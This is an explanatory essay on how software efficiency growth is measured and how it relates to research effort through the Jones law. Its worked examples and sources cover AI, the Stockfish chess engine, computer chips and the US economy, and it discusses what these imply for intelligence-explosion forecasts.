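# Research investment, easy improvements and the measured growth of software efficiency

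## What does it mean to say that software improves at a certain rate?

Software efficiency measures how little computation or data a program needs to reach a given result. Suppose a program needs 1,000 hours of processor time to learn to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs with 95% accuracy. A year later someone publishes a better training method, and the same processor reaches the same accuracy in 500 hours. The hardware and the result are unchanged, so the software's efficiency has doubled.

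The measure is useful because computing progress has two sources that are easy to confuse. An image-recognition system from 2022 may beat one from 2012 because its makers bought more hardware, because they found better methods, or both. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines the two sources as "effective compute", which is the available computing power adjusted for software efficiency, or how well the software uses that power.

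A rate of software improvement covers only part of what programmers achieve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly the old job with less computing power, from capability improvements, where it does something its predecessors could not do or did badly. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation, and there is no obvious way to express that improvement as a number of halvings in computation. The two categories overlap, since a developer who can train the old system with half the computation can use the rest to train a larger and more capable one. The growth rates below describe the part of software progress that researchers know how to measure.

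### From a doubling time to a growth rate

Most studies report a doubling time, the time it takes for efficiency to double or, equivalently, for the computation needed for a fixed result to halve. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a doubling time of nine months for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

The continuous yearly growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of nine months, or 0.75 of a year, gives 0.693 / 0.75, or 0.92 a year. A rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. Because growth compounds within the year, a rate of 0.92 multiplies efficiency by about 2.5 over a year, rather than raising it by 92%. The difference is small at slow rates. For example, 0.11 a year is a gain of about 12%. Continuous rates are convenient because dividing one by another gives the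 relative number of doublings. If one quantity grows at 0.9 a year and another at 0.3, the first doubles three times for each doubling of the second.

Erdil and colleagues collected doubling times for four fields. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate based on 231 models.

| Field | Period | Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Efficiency after one year |
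|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (training computation) | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 0.99 | × 2.7 |
| Computer vision (training computation) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.92 | × 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.76 | × 2.1 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.35 | × 1.4 |
| Linear programming solvers | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.11 | × 1.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a linear programming solver finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The top rate in the table is nine times the bottom one, but the rows do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI points out that the computer vision figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the reinforcement learning figure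 concerns how much experience a program needs to learn. Some of the numbers are also rough. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement for SAT solvers, so they relied on another team's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and used the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips.

### Two ways of measuring it

Researchers cannot measure software efficiency directly, so they infer it either by fixing a target or by fitting a model.

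To measure efficiency against a fixed target, analysts choose a test and a score, list the systems that reached that score, and keep each one that used less computation than any system before it. The line through these record-holders shows how fast the required computation fell, which gives the growth rate of efficiency. Forethought describes an OpenAI analysis that used this method and found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling time for efficiency of about 16 months, or a growth rate of 0.52 a year. Anyone with the list of systems can check the result, but the result depends on the target. For programs that learn to play Atari video games, doubling times for data efficiency ranged from 10 to 18 months, depending on the level of play the analysts chose.

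A fitted model uses all the systems, not just the record-holders. Researchers record the date, computation and score of each system, and estimate how much extra computation raises the score. Later systems tend to score higher than their computation alone would predict. The researchers calculate how much extra computation an older system would have needed to close that gap, and credit that amount to software.

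Chess is the simplest example of this conversion. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, publish the strength of successive versions in Elo points, the standard chess rating, and the number of points the engine gains from extra running time. Erdil and colleagues combine these figures. They count a version that is about 99 points stronger than an older one as twice as efficient, because doubling the older version's running time would have raised its rating by the same amount.

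The nine-month figure for computer vision comes from a model fitted by Erdil and Besiroglu in 2022. Image recognition therefore has two published estimates, 0.52 a year from a fixed target and 0.92 a year from the fitted model. They cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap. They also may not conflict, because Tadepalli gives the 95% interval around the nine months as 4 to 25 months, or 0.33 to 2.1 a year, which includes the fixed-target estimate.

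In a fitted model, "software" covers any improvement that computation does not explain. Economists have the same problem with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. If developers also moved to cleaner training data, the resulting gain is counted as software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put the contribution of data near the top of their list of things researchers should test directly.

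Recent studies use one method to check the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares its fitted estimates with a direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. It also examines how much capability rises when the computing budget stays fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracks the least computation needed to reach a given score on a broad exam-style test, and fits a model that separates the effects of computing power, methods common to the industry, and methods specific to one company.

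Neither method solves a deeper problem. The same improvements can save more computation on a large system than on a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain for language models over ten years with its own finding that the gain at small scale could be only 20-fold. These gains correspond to growth rates of 1.0 and 0.3 a year for nominally the same progress. The four published estimates of AI efficiency growth that Tadepalli pools range from 0.09 to 1.17. A single rate for a field is an average over sizes and tasks, and a different average could give a quite different rate.

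### Research effort

Efficiency rises because people look for improvements, try them out and keep the ones that work. Research effort is whatever goes into that search, such as researchers, experiments, computing power or money. No one keeps a full record of it for any field, so each study uses a proxy for it.

For most of their fields, Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count how many people had published on the subject. For Stockfish, they used a more direct measure of the work, the number of test runs completed each day on the platform where volunteers try out proposed changes. Ho and Whitfill counted papers in one estimate and combined OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on computing power in another. Economists who start from research budgets usually divide them by researchers' wages, so that a pay rise isn't counted as more research.

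All of these can go wrong, most often because of a poor choice about what to include. Language models rely on "residual connections", a way of wiring a neural network that owes much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers omits some of the research that made language models better. A count of people omits the growing amount of computing power that each of them has for experiments. The effort behind better chess engines could include only the people working on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues see a case for either, and note that the choice matters a good deal in a young field, because a narrow count starts from a lower base and can grow far faster than a broad one.

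### The Jones law of motion

To connect effort with efficiency, nearly everyone in this literature uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wrote it to describe productivity in a whole economy; others have since applied it to computer chips, crops, medicines and software. It reads:

growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

- A is software efficiency. The left-hand side is its proportional growth rate, the kind of number in the table above.
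- I is research effort at that moment.
- Theta is a constant that sets the general pace and takes care of the units.
- Beta is the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. If beta is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same effort brings only half the growth rate. If beta is 0.5, it brings about 71% of it. At zero, improvements never get harder to find.
- Lambda is the exponent for how much faster progress goes when more effort is applied at the same moment. If lambda is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, because people duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

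A positive beta represents the low-hanging-fruit effect. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and they can find each one only once.

The returns to research, r, equal lambda divided by beta. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If lambda is 1 and beta is 0.5, r is 2, and doubling the effort eventually makes the software four times as efficient. Some authors, including Forethought, define r by doublings of cumulative research instead of current research effort. When effort grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate, so the two definitions give the same r.

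### What the dispute is about

A field's software may improve quickly because improvements are easy to find, or because people put a lot of effort into it in a short time, even though improvements were no easier to find than usual. We can't distinguish these cases from the measured growth of software efficiency alone.

Even the simplest estimate of r depends heavily on how research effort is measured. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli takes 0.92 a year for the efficiency of AI software and 0.86 for research effort, based on staff growth at leading AI companies, and gets an r of 1.07. The same paper mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.21. Dividing the same efficiency growth by this rate gives an r of about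 4.4. The lower estimate implies that returns to AI research are modest and that fast progress comes from very fast hiring, while the higher one implies that returns are extraordinarily high.

An estimate overstates r if effort grew faster than assumed, and understates it if effort grew more slowly. Only the growth of effort matters, not its level, so a study can miss half the researchers in a field without biasing r, provided that the missing half grew at the same pace as the rest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make this point about neighbouring fields and conclude that imperfect counts could bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill suspect that estimates confined to AI companies are too low, because academic research probably grew more slowly than the companies did, and including it would lower the growth of effort.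 Leaving out computing power would instead make estimates too high, because it rose steeply over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to software research may have come from the extra hardware.

Forecasters care because AI systems may come to do this research themselves. Research effort would then depend on how efficient the software is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the amount of AI labour as the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. Each improvement would therefore increase the labour available to find the next one, and in the simplest models progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. By the simple ratio, an estimate of 1.2 drops below 1 if research effort grew just over 20% faster than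 assumed, while an estimate of 1.9 would stay above 1 even if effort grew almost 90% faster.

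## Does faster-growing investment raise measured software growth?

If the Jones law is right, faster-growing research investment raises measured software growth, and in the long run the effect is proportional. When research effort grows twice as fast in one field as in another, software in that field eventually improves twice as fast, even if its problems are no easier. The size of a field matters much less. Given the same returns to research, a field with ten thousand researchers and a field with a hundred eventually improve at the same rate if both grow at the same pace.

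### Deriving the steady rate

Write g for the growth rate of efficiency. Under the Jones law, g = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log g = log theta − beta × log A + lambda × log I

The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate. So if we differentiate with respect to time, log A becomes g and log I becomes the growth of effort. Theta is constant and drops out:

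growth rate of g = lambda × growth of effort − beta × g

Multiplying both sides by g gives

dg/dt = g × (lambda × growth of effort − beta × g)

Two forces oppose each other inside the bracket. Growing effort pushes the rate of progress up, while progress itself pushes it down, because each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find. The downward push gets stronger as g rises, so g climbs when it is low and falls when it is high. It stops changing when the bracket equals zero:

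g = (lambda / beta) × growth of effort = r × growth of effort

This is balanced growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same result for AI research and add that it holds approximately whenever g is roughly constant. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use a richer model in which research needs equipment as well as people, and economic growth increases the money available for equipment. The steady rate of progress in that model is still a fixed multiple of the labour force's growth rate.

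### Two fields with equally hard problems

Suppose two fields both have a beta of 1 and a lambda of 1.4, so that r is 1.4. These values are close to the averages, 1.01 and 1.40, that Chan and colleagues calculate from estimates for three branches of AI. The fields differ only in how fast research effort grows, which is 0.64 a year in the popular field and 0.07 in the quiet one. These are roughly the rates that published author counts imply for computer vision and linear programming.

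| | Popular field | Quiet field |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effort per year | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Growth of efficiency per year | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time of efficiency | 9 months | 7 years |
| Effort after ten years | × 600 | × 2.0 |
| Efficiency after ten years | × 7,800 | × 2.7 |

Efficiency grows nine times as fast in the popular field. This gap is about as wide as the measured one between language models and linear programming, but it comes entirely from faster growth in effort. A doubling of effort produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency in both fields. Someone who looked only at the doubling times would wrongly conclude that improvements are far easier to find in the popular field.

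The example shows how much the growth of research effort could explain, but real fields also differ in r. Erdil and colleagues report that in the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by about 5.2% a year from 1948 to 2014 while productivity grew by 1.4%, which gives an r of about 0.27. With an r that low, efficiency in the quiet field would double only every 37 years. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked models of this kind against growth rates of a few percent a year. The popular field is far outside that range, so the equation may not hold there.

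### A jump in effort and a lasting rise in its growth

The steady rate depends only on how fast effort grows, but the rate at any moment also depends on how much effort there is. A burst of funding can therefore produce years of fast progress that the field can't sustain.

If the quiet field's staff doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at 0.07 a year, progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and then slows down again. If the staff instead starts at its original size but its growth rate rises permanently to 0.64 a year, the rate of progress stays the same at first, then rises for several years until it reaches the popular field's rate.

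| Time after the change | g if effort doubles once | g if effort growth rises for good |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Immediately after | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2 years | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 5 years | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 years | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 20 years | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The reason is easiest to see when beta is 1, because efficiency is then a running total, and each year adds an amount that depends only on that year's effort. Doubling the staff immediately makes the yearly addition much larger, but the total hasn't yet grown to match, so percentage growth jumps. As the larger additions build up the total, percentage growth falls back to its old rate, though the software ends up 2.6 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

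A study that measures a field during such an adjustment can get r badly wrong. Over the five years after the one-off jump, efficiency in the quiet field grows by an average of 0.20 a year. Dividing that by effort growth of 0.07 gives an r of 2.8, twice the true value. Over the five years after the lasting rise, efficiency grows by an average of 0.47 a year. Dividing that by effort growth of 0.64 gives an r of 0.74, about half the true value.

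The danger lasts longer when lambda or the growth of effort is lower. Near the steady rate, the remaining gap halves roughly every 0.69 / (lambda × growth of effort) years, which is nine months in the popular field and seven years in the quiet one. Erdil and colleagues prove that if effort rises continuously, the simple growth-rate ratio approaches the true r as lambda gets large.

The chess engine Stockfish seems to be a case of slow adjustment. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while research effort, measured in completed test runs, grew by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the detailed record, they got a lambda of 0.39, a beta of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. With those values, 23% effort growth could sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year, and a faster rate would take nearly eight years to fall halfway to that level. About a decade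 of data is therefore too short for the ratio to settle. The average is also hard to interpret because efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions.

### Duplicated work

The lambda of 1.4 in the two-field example is probably too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers on a given day more than doubles the progress they make that day. Economists usually expect progress to less than double, because researchers duplicate or wait for one another's work. They call this effect "stepping on toes", and Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research in many fields that found it fairly strong. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that lambda is at most 1.

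High estimates of lambda come from thin data. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only a single overall growth rate of efficiency, and their 90% interval for lambda runs from 0.29 to 6.0. More years of data don't necessarily help. If effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, r can be estimated but lambda and beta can't be separated, since a lambda of 0.7 and a beta of 0.5 produce the same steady rate as 1.4 and 1. In the figures for the US economy, the two series move together so closely that 67 years of records provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating the exponents separately.

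Researchers find lower values of lambda where they have more detailed data. The chess estimate of 0.39 means that doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by 31%. Besiroglu and colleagues compared computer vision papers from the same year and measured how far each improved on the standard systems of the time. In their pooled results, doubling a team's human capital, a measure of the authors' research records, was associated with 21% to 23% faster progress, and doubling its computing power with 11% to 13%. These results don't establish lambda for the whole field, because a comparison between teams can't detect duplicated work, and some of the gain from computing power may come from training bigger systems without improving the software.

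Doubling spending speeds up progress even less than doubling research labour does. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies the chess value, rounded to 0.4, by 0.35 because extra spending turns only partly into extra research labour. The result is 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by about 10%.

Duplication reduces how much progress investment produces. If lambda in the popular field were 0.4 and beta still 1, efficiency would double every 2.7 years instead of every nine months, but faster effort growth would still mean proportionally faster progress. Duplication also makes it expensive to get results sooner. With a lambda of 0.4, a thousand researchers make as much progress in one year as a hundred would in two and a half, but they cost as much as the hundred would over ten years.

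### What it means to call a growth rate "inflated"

Someone who says that investment has inflated a field's software growth might mean that the software did improve at the reported rate, but only because effort grew so quickly. In that case, the popular field's rate of 0.90 and its r of 1.4 are both correct, and anyone can run the better programs. The only mistake would be to treat 0.90 as a sign that improvements are easy to find.

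The word might also mean that analysts undercounted the growth of effort and so overstated r. For an estimate that comes from the growth-rate ratio, the correction is simple, because the measured growth of efficiency stays the same and only the number underneath it changes:

true r = estimated r × assumed effort growth ÷ true effort growth

Suppose an analyst counts published authors, finds that effort grew at a rate of 0.64 and calculates an r of 1.4. If companies were also hiring many people who never published, and total effort grew at 0.90, the true r is 1.4 × 0.64 / 0.90, or about 1.0. Overestimating effort growth has the opposite effect and makes r too low. In a rough calculation for AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, a rate of 1.10, which gives an r of 1. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to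 threefold a year. If total effort only doubled each year, a rate of 0.69, r would be 1.6.

Estimates based on spending also have to allow for rising prices. Cunningham and colleagues subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending, though they note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. It can also be unclear whose research effort to count. Erdil and colleagues quote a well-known study of research productivity in which the researchers wanted to include the falling price of light. They gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to add up the research behind them.

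The correction is exact only in balanced growth. If a field is still adjusting to a jump in effort, an analyst could get the wrong r even with a correct count of researchers.

A third possibility is that a fast rate will not carry over to a field or period in which funding grows more slowly, and forecasters have more reason to worry about this one. The measured rate and r may both be accurate, but forecasters would be wrong to reuse the old rate instead of multiplying r by the new growth of effort. If effort growth in the popular field fell from 0.64 to 0.20, the steady rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.28, at which efficiency doubles every two and a half years. Progress would slow to about half its old rate within two years. If effort stopped growing, progress would keep slowing.

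### Does money bring progress or follow it?

All of this assumes that effort causes progress. The main objection is that money flows to fields that already look promising, so causation may run the other way. AI certainly attracts money like this. Cunningham and colleagues include the feedback loop in their model, where better systems bring in revenue and investment that pay for more research. They add that AI companies rely mostly on outside investors, who invest because of what they expect the technology to do later.

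An extreme case shows how misleading the simple ratio could be. Suppose research effort has no effect on efficiency, so lambda is zero, and efficiency grows at 0.90 a year for some other reason. If funders raise budgets by 0.71% for every 1% gain in efficiency, effort grows at 0.64 a year. The ratio is then 1.4, the same as in the popular field, but it reflects only how funders respond to efficiency gains.

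The extreme case is unlikely, and a milder version of the objection does less damage than one might think. As long as the Jones law holds and theta stays constant, g equals r times the growth of effort in balanced growth, whatever made the effort grow. Funders may chase success as much as they like. The trouble starts when something other than the counted effort speeds up a field and also attracts money to it, such as faster chips or ideas from a neighbouring field. Theta then grows as well, and the steady rate becomes

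g = r × growth of effort + (growth of theta) / beta

If theta grew at 0.20 a year in the popular field, efficiency would grow at about 1.10, and the ratio would give an r of 1.7 instead of 1.4.

The bias can also go the other way. Erdil and colleagues warn that their estimates could understate or overstate the effect of effort on progress, depending on how people choose what to work on. For example, if chess programmers run more tests when improvements become harder to find, effort will be highest when progress is slowest, and a fitted lambda will be too low.

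A basic test is whether the data fit better when effort has some influence than when it has none. Erdil and colleagues found that the improvement in fit was not statistically significant for US productivity data (p = 0.13). The number of researchers may well matter, but those data don't show it. The improvement was significant for the Stockfish data (p = 0.004), but this shows only that effort and progress are related, which could be because promising periods attract more testing.

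Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, a variable that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. A lottery that decided which of several equally promising fields received a large grant would be close to ideal. If the winners then improved faster, their promise could not be the explanation. The price of computer chips would be a poor instrument. Cheaper chips allow more experiments, but they also affect progress directly by changing which algorithms are worth using.

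Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found none. Every candidate either lacked enough data or required a causal assumption hardly more believable than assuming that effort is unrelated to promise. Finding one would be even harder in most other software fields. An instrument usually removes bias but makes the estimate noisier, which is a bad trade when the only data for a field is one average growth rate over ten or twenty years. Ideas also spread, so a change in one laboratory's budget affects its competitors' software as well as its own.

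The closest work in AI research is by Whitfill and Wu, who studied four AI companies. They used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, reasoning that these wages affect what a company pays its researchers but don't directly change how AI research works. This helps to show how readily companies replace researchers with computing power when researchers become more expensive, but not how much faster software improves when total effort rises. Whitfill and Wu were still looking for better instruments and planned to run randomised trials.

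Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give their own teams random amounts of staff and computing power. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose a cheaper version that uses AI systems in place of extra staff. Cheaper still would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They mainly want to learn how well staff and computing power substitute for each other, but a trial that varied both together could also measure lambda within a team. It would provide little information about beta, because improvements would have little time to get harder to find over a few months.

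## How do easy improvements slow progress once they are used up?

If no one has tried to speed up a program, the first person to study it may find something wasteful and fix it in an afternoon. The next gain of the same size may take a month, and the one after that a year. In the Jones law, beta measures how quickly further gains get harder. At constant effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^beta times as long as the one before, or twice as long if beta is 1.

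### Why the easy gains come first

Researchers can use up the easy improvements first even if they do not know which problems are easy. *Theory behind logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) considers a field with many separate problems and compares several orders in which people might tackle them. Well-informed researchers would start with the problems that offer the most benefit relative to the work required. Researchers who knew nothing would spread their effort equally over all the problems, but they would still finish the easy ones first, because those need the least work.

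Suppose ten possible improvements to a program take about a month each, ten take two months, ten take four, and so on. Each raises efficiency by 7%, so a batch of ten roughly doubles it. The batches take 10, 20 and 40 months, which corresponds to a beta of 1. If each batch were four times as hard as the last, beta would be 2. Beta therefore depends on how much harder each batch is than the last, and its value can't be worked out from theory alone.

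Theory suggests that if the difficulty of problems ranges fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each doubling of total resources yields about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns. Forethought applies it to software by assuming that each new idea improves efficiency by some percentage. The benefit is then measured in doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency a fixed number of times. The Jones law behaves the same way in the long run.

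The rule is only approximate. Cotton-Barratt tried it on 100 imaginary problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. The return to further work should have halved as effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but it fell only by a factor of 1.4, because the researchers were running out of problems and concentrating on the few left. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The rule also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

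In a companion essay from 2015, Cotton-Barratt looks for the pattern in real fields. The number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed roughly level while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace even though resources grew exponentially. Both fit the rule, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that drug research may have slowed for other reasons too.

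### Progress at constant effort

The effect is easiest to see in a field that stops growing. The previous section derived an equation for how the growth rate of efficiency, g, changes over time. When effort is constant, only one term of it remains:

dg/dt = −beta × g²

This means that 1/g rises by beta every year. If the field starts at a rate of g0, then after t years

g = g0 / (1 + beta × g0 × t)

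The doubling time is 0.69 / g, so it lengthens by 0.69 × beta years with every year that passes, whatever the starting rate.

Erdil and colleagues estimate a beta of 0.985 for computer vision, where efficiency grew at 0.92 a year. If research effort had stopped growing at that point, the field would have slowed like this:

| Years at constant effort | Growth rate per year | Doubling time at that rate | Efficiency | Efficiency if growth had stayed at 0.92 |
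|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 9 months | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 17 months | × 1.9 | × 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 25 months | × 2.9 | × 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4.2 years | × 5.7 | × 99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7.6 years | × 10 | × 9,900 |

Efficiency keeps rising, but with beta this close to 1 it rises by nearly the same amount each year, so growth that was exponential becomes nearly linear. Because the percentage growth rate keeps falling, the first full doubling takes 13 months, the next 26 and the one after that 51.

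The value of 0.985 is very uncertain. Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.22 to 4.05, which puts the doubling time after five years anywhere between 18 months and 15 years. The central estimate also mostly reflects the range of values, centred on 1, that they had to assume at the start. Using a single average growth rate for the whole field narrowed that range but didn't move its middle much.

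Chess provides better evidence that beta is above zero in software. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency for the Stockfish engine, and their beta estimate of 0.48 has a standard error of only 0.07. At that value, each year of constant testing would add four months to the doubling time. The estimate assumes that the Jones law is the right model and that testing effort does not respond to how promising the work looks.

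### How growing effort hides the slowdown

Published trends in AI rarely look like the table. The efficiency of image recognition and language models has grown roughly exponentially, as Forethought points out, with no obvious bend. Improvements could still have been getting harder to find, because research effort was growing too, and in balanced growth the extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty.

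Under the central estimates for computer vision, effort has to grow at 0.64 a year to keep efficiency growing at 0.92 a year. The field must double its effort every 13 months to maintain that pace, so the growth each researcher contributes halves over the same period. On a logarithmic chart, efficiency would follow a straight line until the year hiring stopped.

If effort has some influence on progress, a steady rate of progress combined with fast-growing effort is evidence that improvements are getting harder to find. If beta were zero, progress would speed up as the field grew. Effort that grows at 0.64 a year increases about 600-fold in ten years, so with beta at zero, the growth rate would have risen thirteenfold even with a lambda of 0.4, which implies a lot of duplicated work. A steady rate could also mean that effort has no influence at all, and a trend line can't rule that out.

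### Young fields

A new field has most of its easy improvements ahead of it, so even a modest research effort can produce very fast growth for a while. An analyst who divides that growth by the growth of effort will overestimate r.

Suppose lambda is 1.4 and beta is 1, so the true r is 1.4, and effort grows at 0.20 a year. The field can then sustain efficiency growth of 0.28 a year. If efficiency is growing at 0.92 when measurements begin, it will average 0.48 over the first five years, and the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. After ten years of data the ratio is still 2.0, and after twenty it is 1.7. The ratio stays above the true r because the early gains, though real, came from easy improvements that the field could use only once.

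The bias may be larger than the Jones law implies, because returns at the start of a field can be better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total, and in young fields with its square root. If a field grew from 100 people to 10,000, the logarithm would double while the square root would increase tenfold. The number of first-rate contributors is only a rough proxy for progress, though.

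A young field can also produce an underestimate. If effort has only just begun to grow quickly, efficiency lags behind and the ratio comes out too low, as in the previous section's example of a lasting rise in effort growth. To tell which error applies, an analyst needs to know how the growth rate changed over time. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating the Jones law's three unknowns takes measurements of efficiency on at least four dates, even with noiseless data. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, they had only one average growth rate each.

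### Chips, crops, medicine and the US economy

Economists have much longer records for other technologies. The best-known study of them, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), grew out of an old dispute about economic growth. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen enormously while productivity growth had not. Romer's defenders replied that the number of products had also grown, so research per product might have stayed the same.

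Bloom and colleagues tested this reply by looking at individual products. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, and calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages. If the defenders were right, research productivity should have been stable for each product, but it fell in every area Bloom and colleagues examined.

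- **Computer chips.** The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers.
- **Crops.** The study compared growth in the yields of several crops with the research devoted to them. Yields rose roughly in a straight line, which means that their percentage growth was slowing.
- **Medicine.** The output was years of life saved through lower death rates from particular diseases. For heart disease and various cancers, research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.
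- **The US economy.** The output was total factor productivity, and research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s.

Returns to research can be high even when research productivity falls. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled almost 22 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r is about 5. If lambda is 1, beta is about 0.2. Each doubling was only slightly harder than the last, but chips improved by a factor of several million in total, so the work came to require 18 times as many researchers.

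In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, so r is only about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues put beta at about 3.1, assuming a lambda of 1, so once productivity has doubled, the same research effort produces only about 12% of the growth it did before. If research effort stopped growing, the economy's growth rate would still take 23 years to halve, compared with 13 months for computer vision, because an economy that improves by 1.4% a year uses up its easy improvements slowly.

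### The criticism and the reply

The most detailed attack on the study comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Part of it concerns research effort. They show how a few adjustments could remove the 18-fold increase in chip researchers:

- Bloom and colleagues themselves get an 8-fold increase when they leave out the companies' research on things other than semiconductors.
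- If half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase would be 4-fold.
- If the most gifted engineers had moved to software, and the typical chip researcher therefore had a quarter as many ideas, effective effort would not have grown at all.
- If ageing companies had also become twice as bad at turning ideas into products, effective effort would have halved.

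Guzey and colleagues assume constant required effort only as a hypothetical exercise, and they think it very unlikely to be true. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the world had as many researchers of equal quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They also argue that dividing spending by wages already accounts for differences in talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt this, because pay varies less than ability does.

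The adjustment for other uses of semiconductors matters even without the guesses about talent and ageing companies. If effort rose only 4-fold, r for chips would be about 11 instead of 5, meaning that improvements still became harder to find, but more slowly.

Guzey and colleagues mainly criticize how the study measures progress. The result for chips assumes that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity would have risen 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues answer that ideas have no natural unit, and that they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. This answer is good enough for software efficiency, because r concerns doublings and doesn't depend on the size of an idea.

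The objection to the figures for the whole economy is more serious. Recessions and badly allocated resources can push total factor productivity down for years, so it is a poor guide to how many improvements researchers have found. In the US it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970.

Erdil and colleagues found a further weakness when they fitted the same US data with a version of the Jones law that allows for random fluctuations. They estimated a lambda of 1.33 and a beta of 5.42, which give an r of 0.245, close to the original result. Despite the long record, both exponents had large standard errors, about 0.8 for lambda and 2.5 for beta. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative lambda, which would mean that adding researchers slows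 progress. This is consistent with the test in the previous section, in which they could not reject a model where research effort has no influence (p = 0.13).

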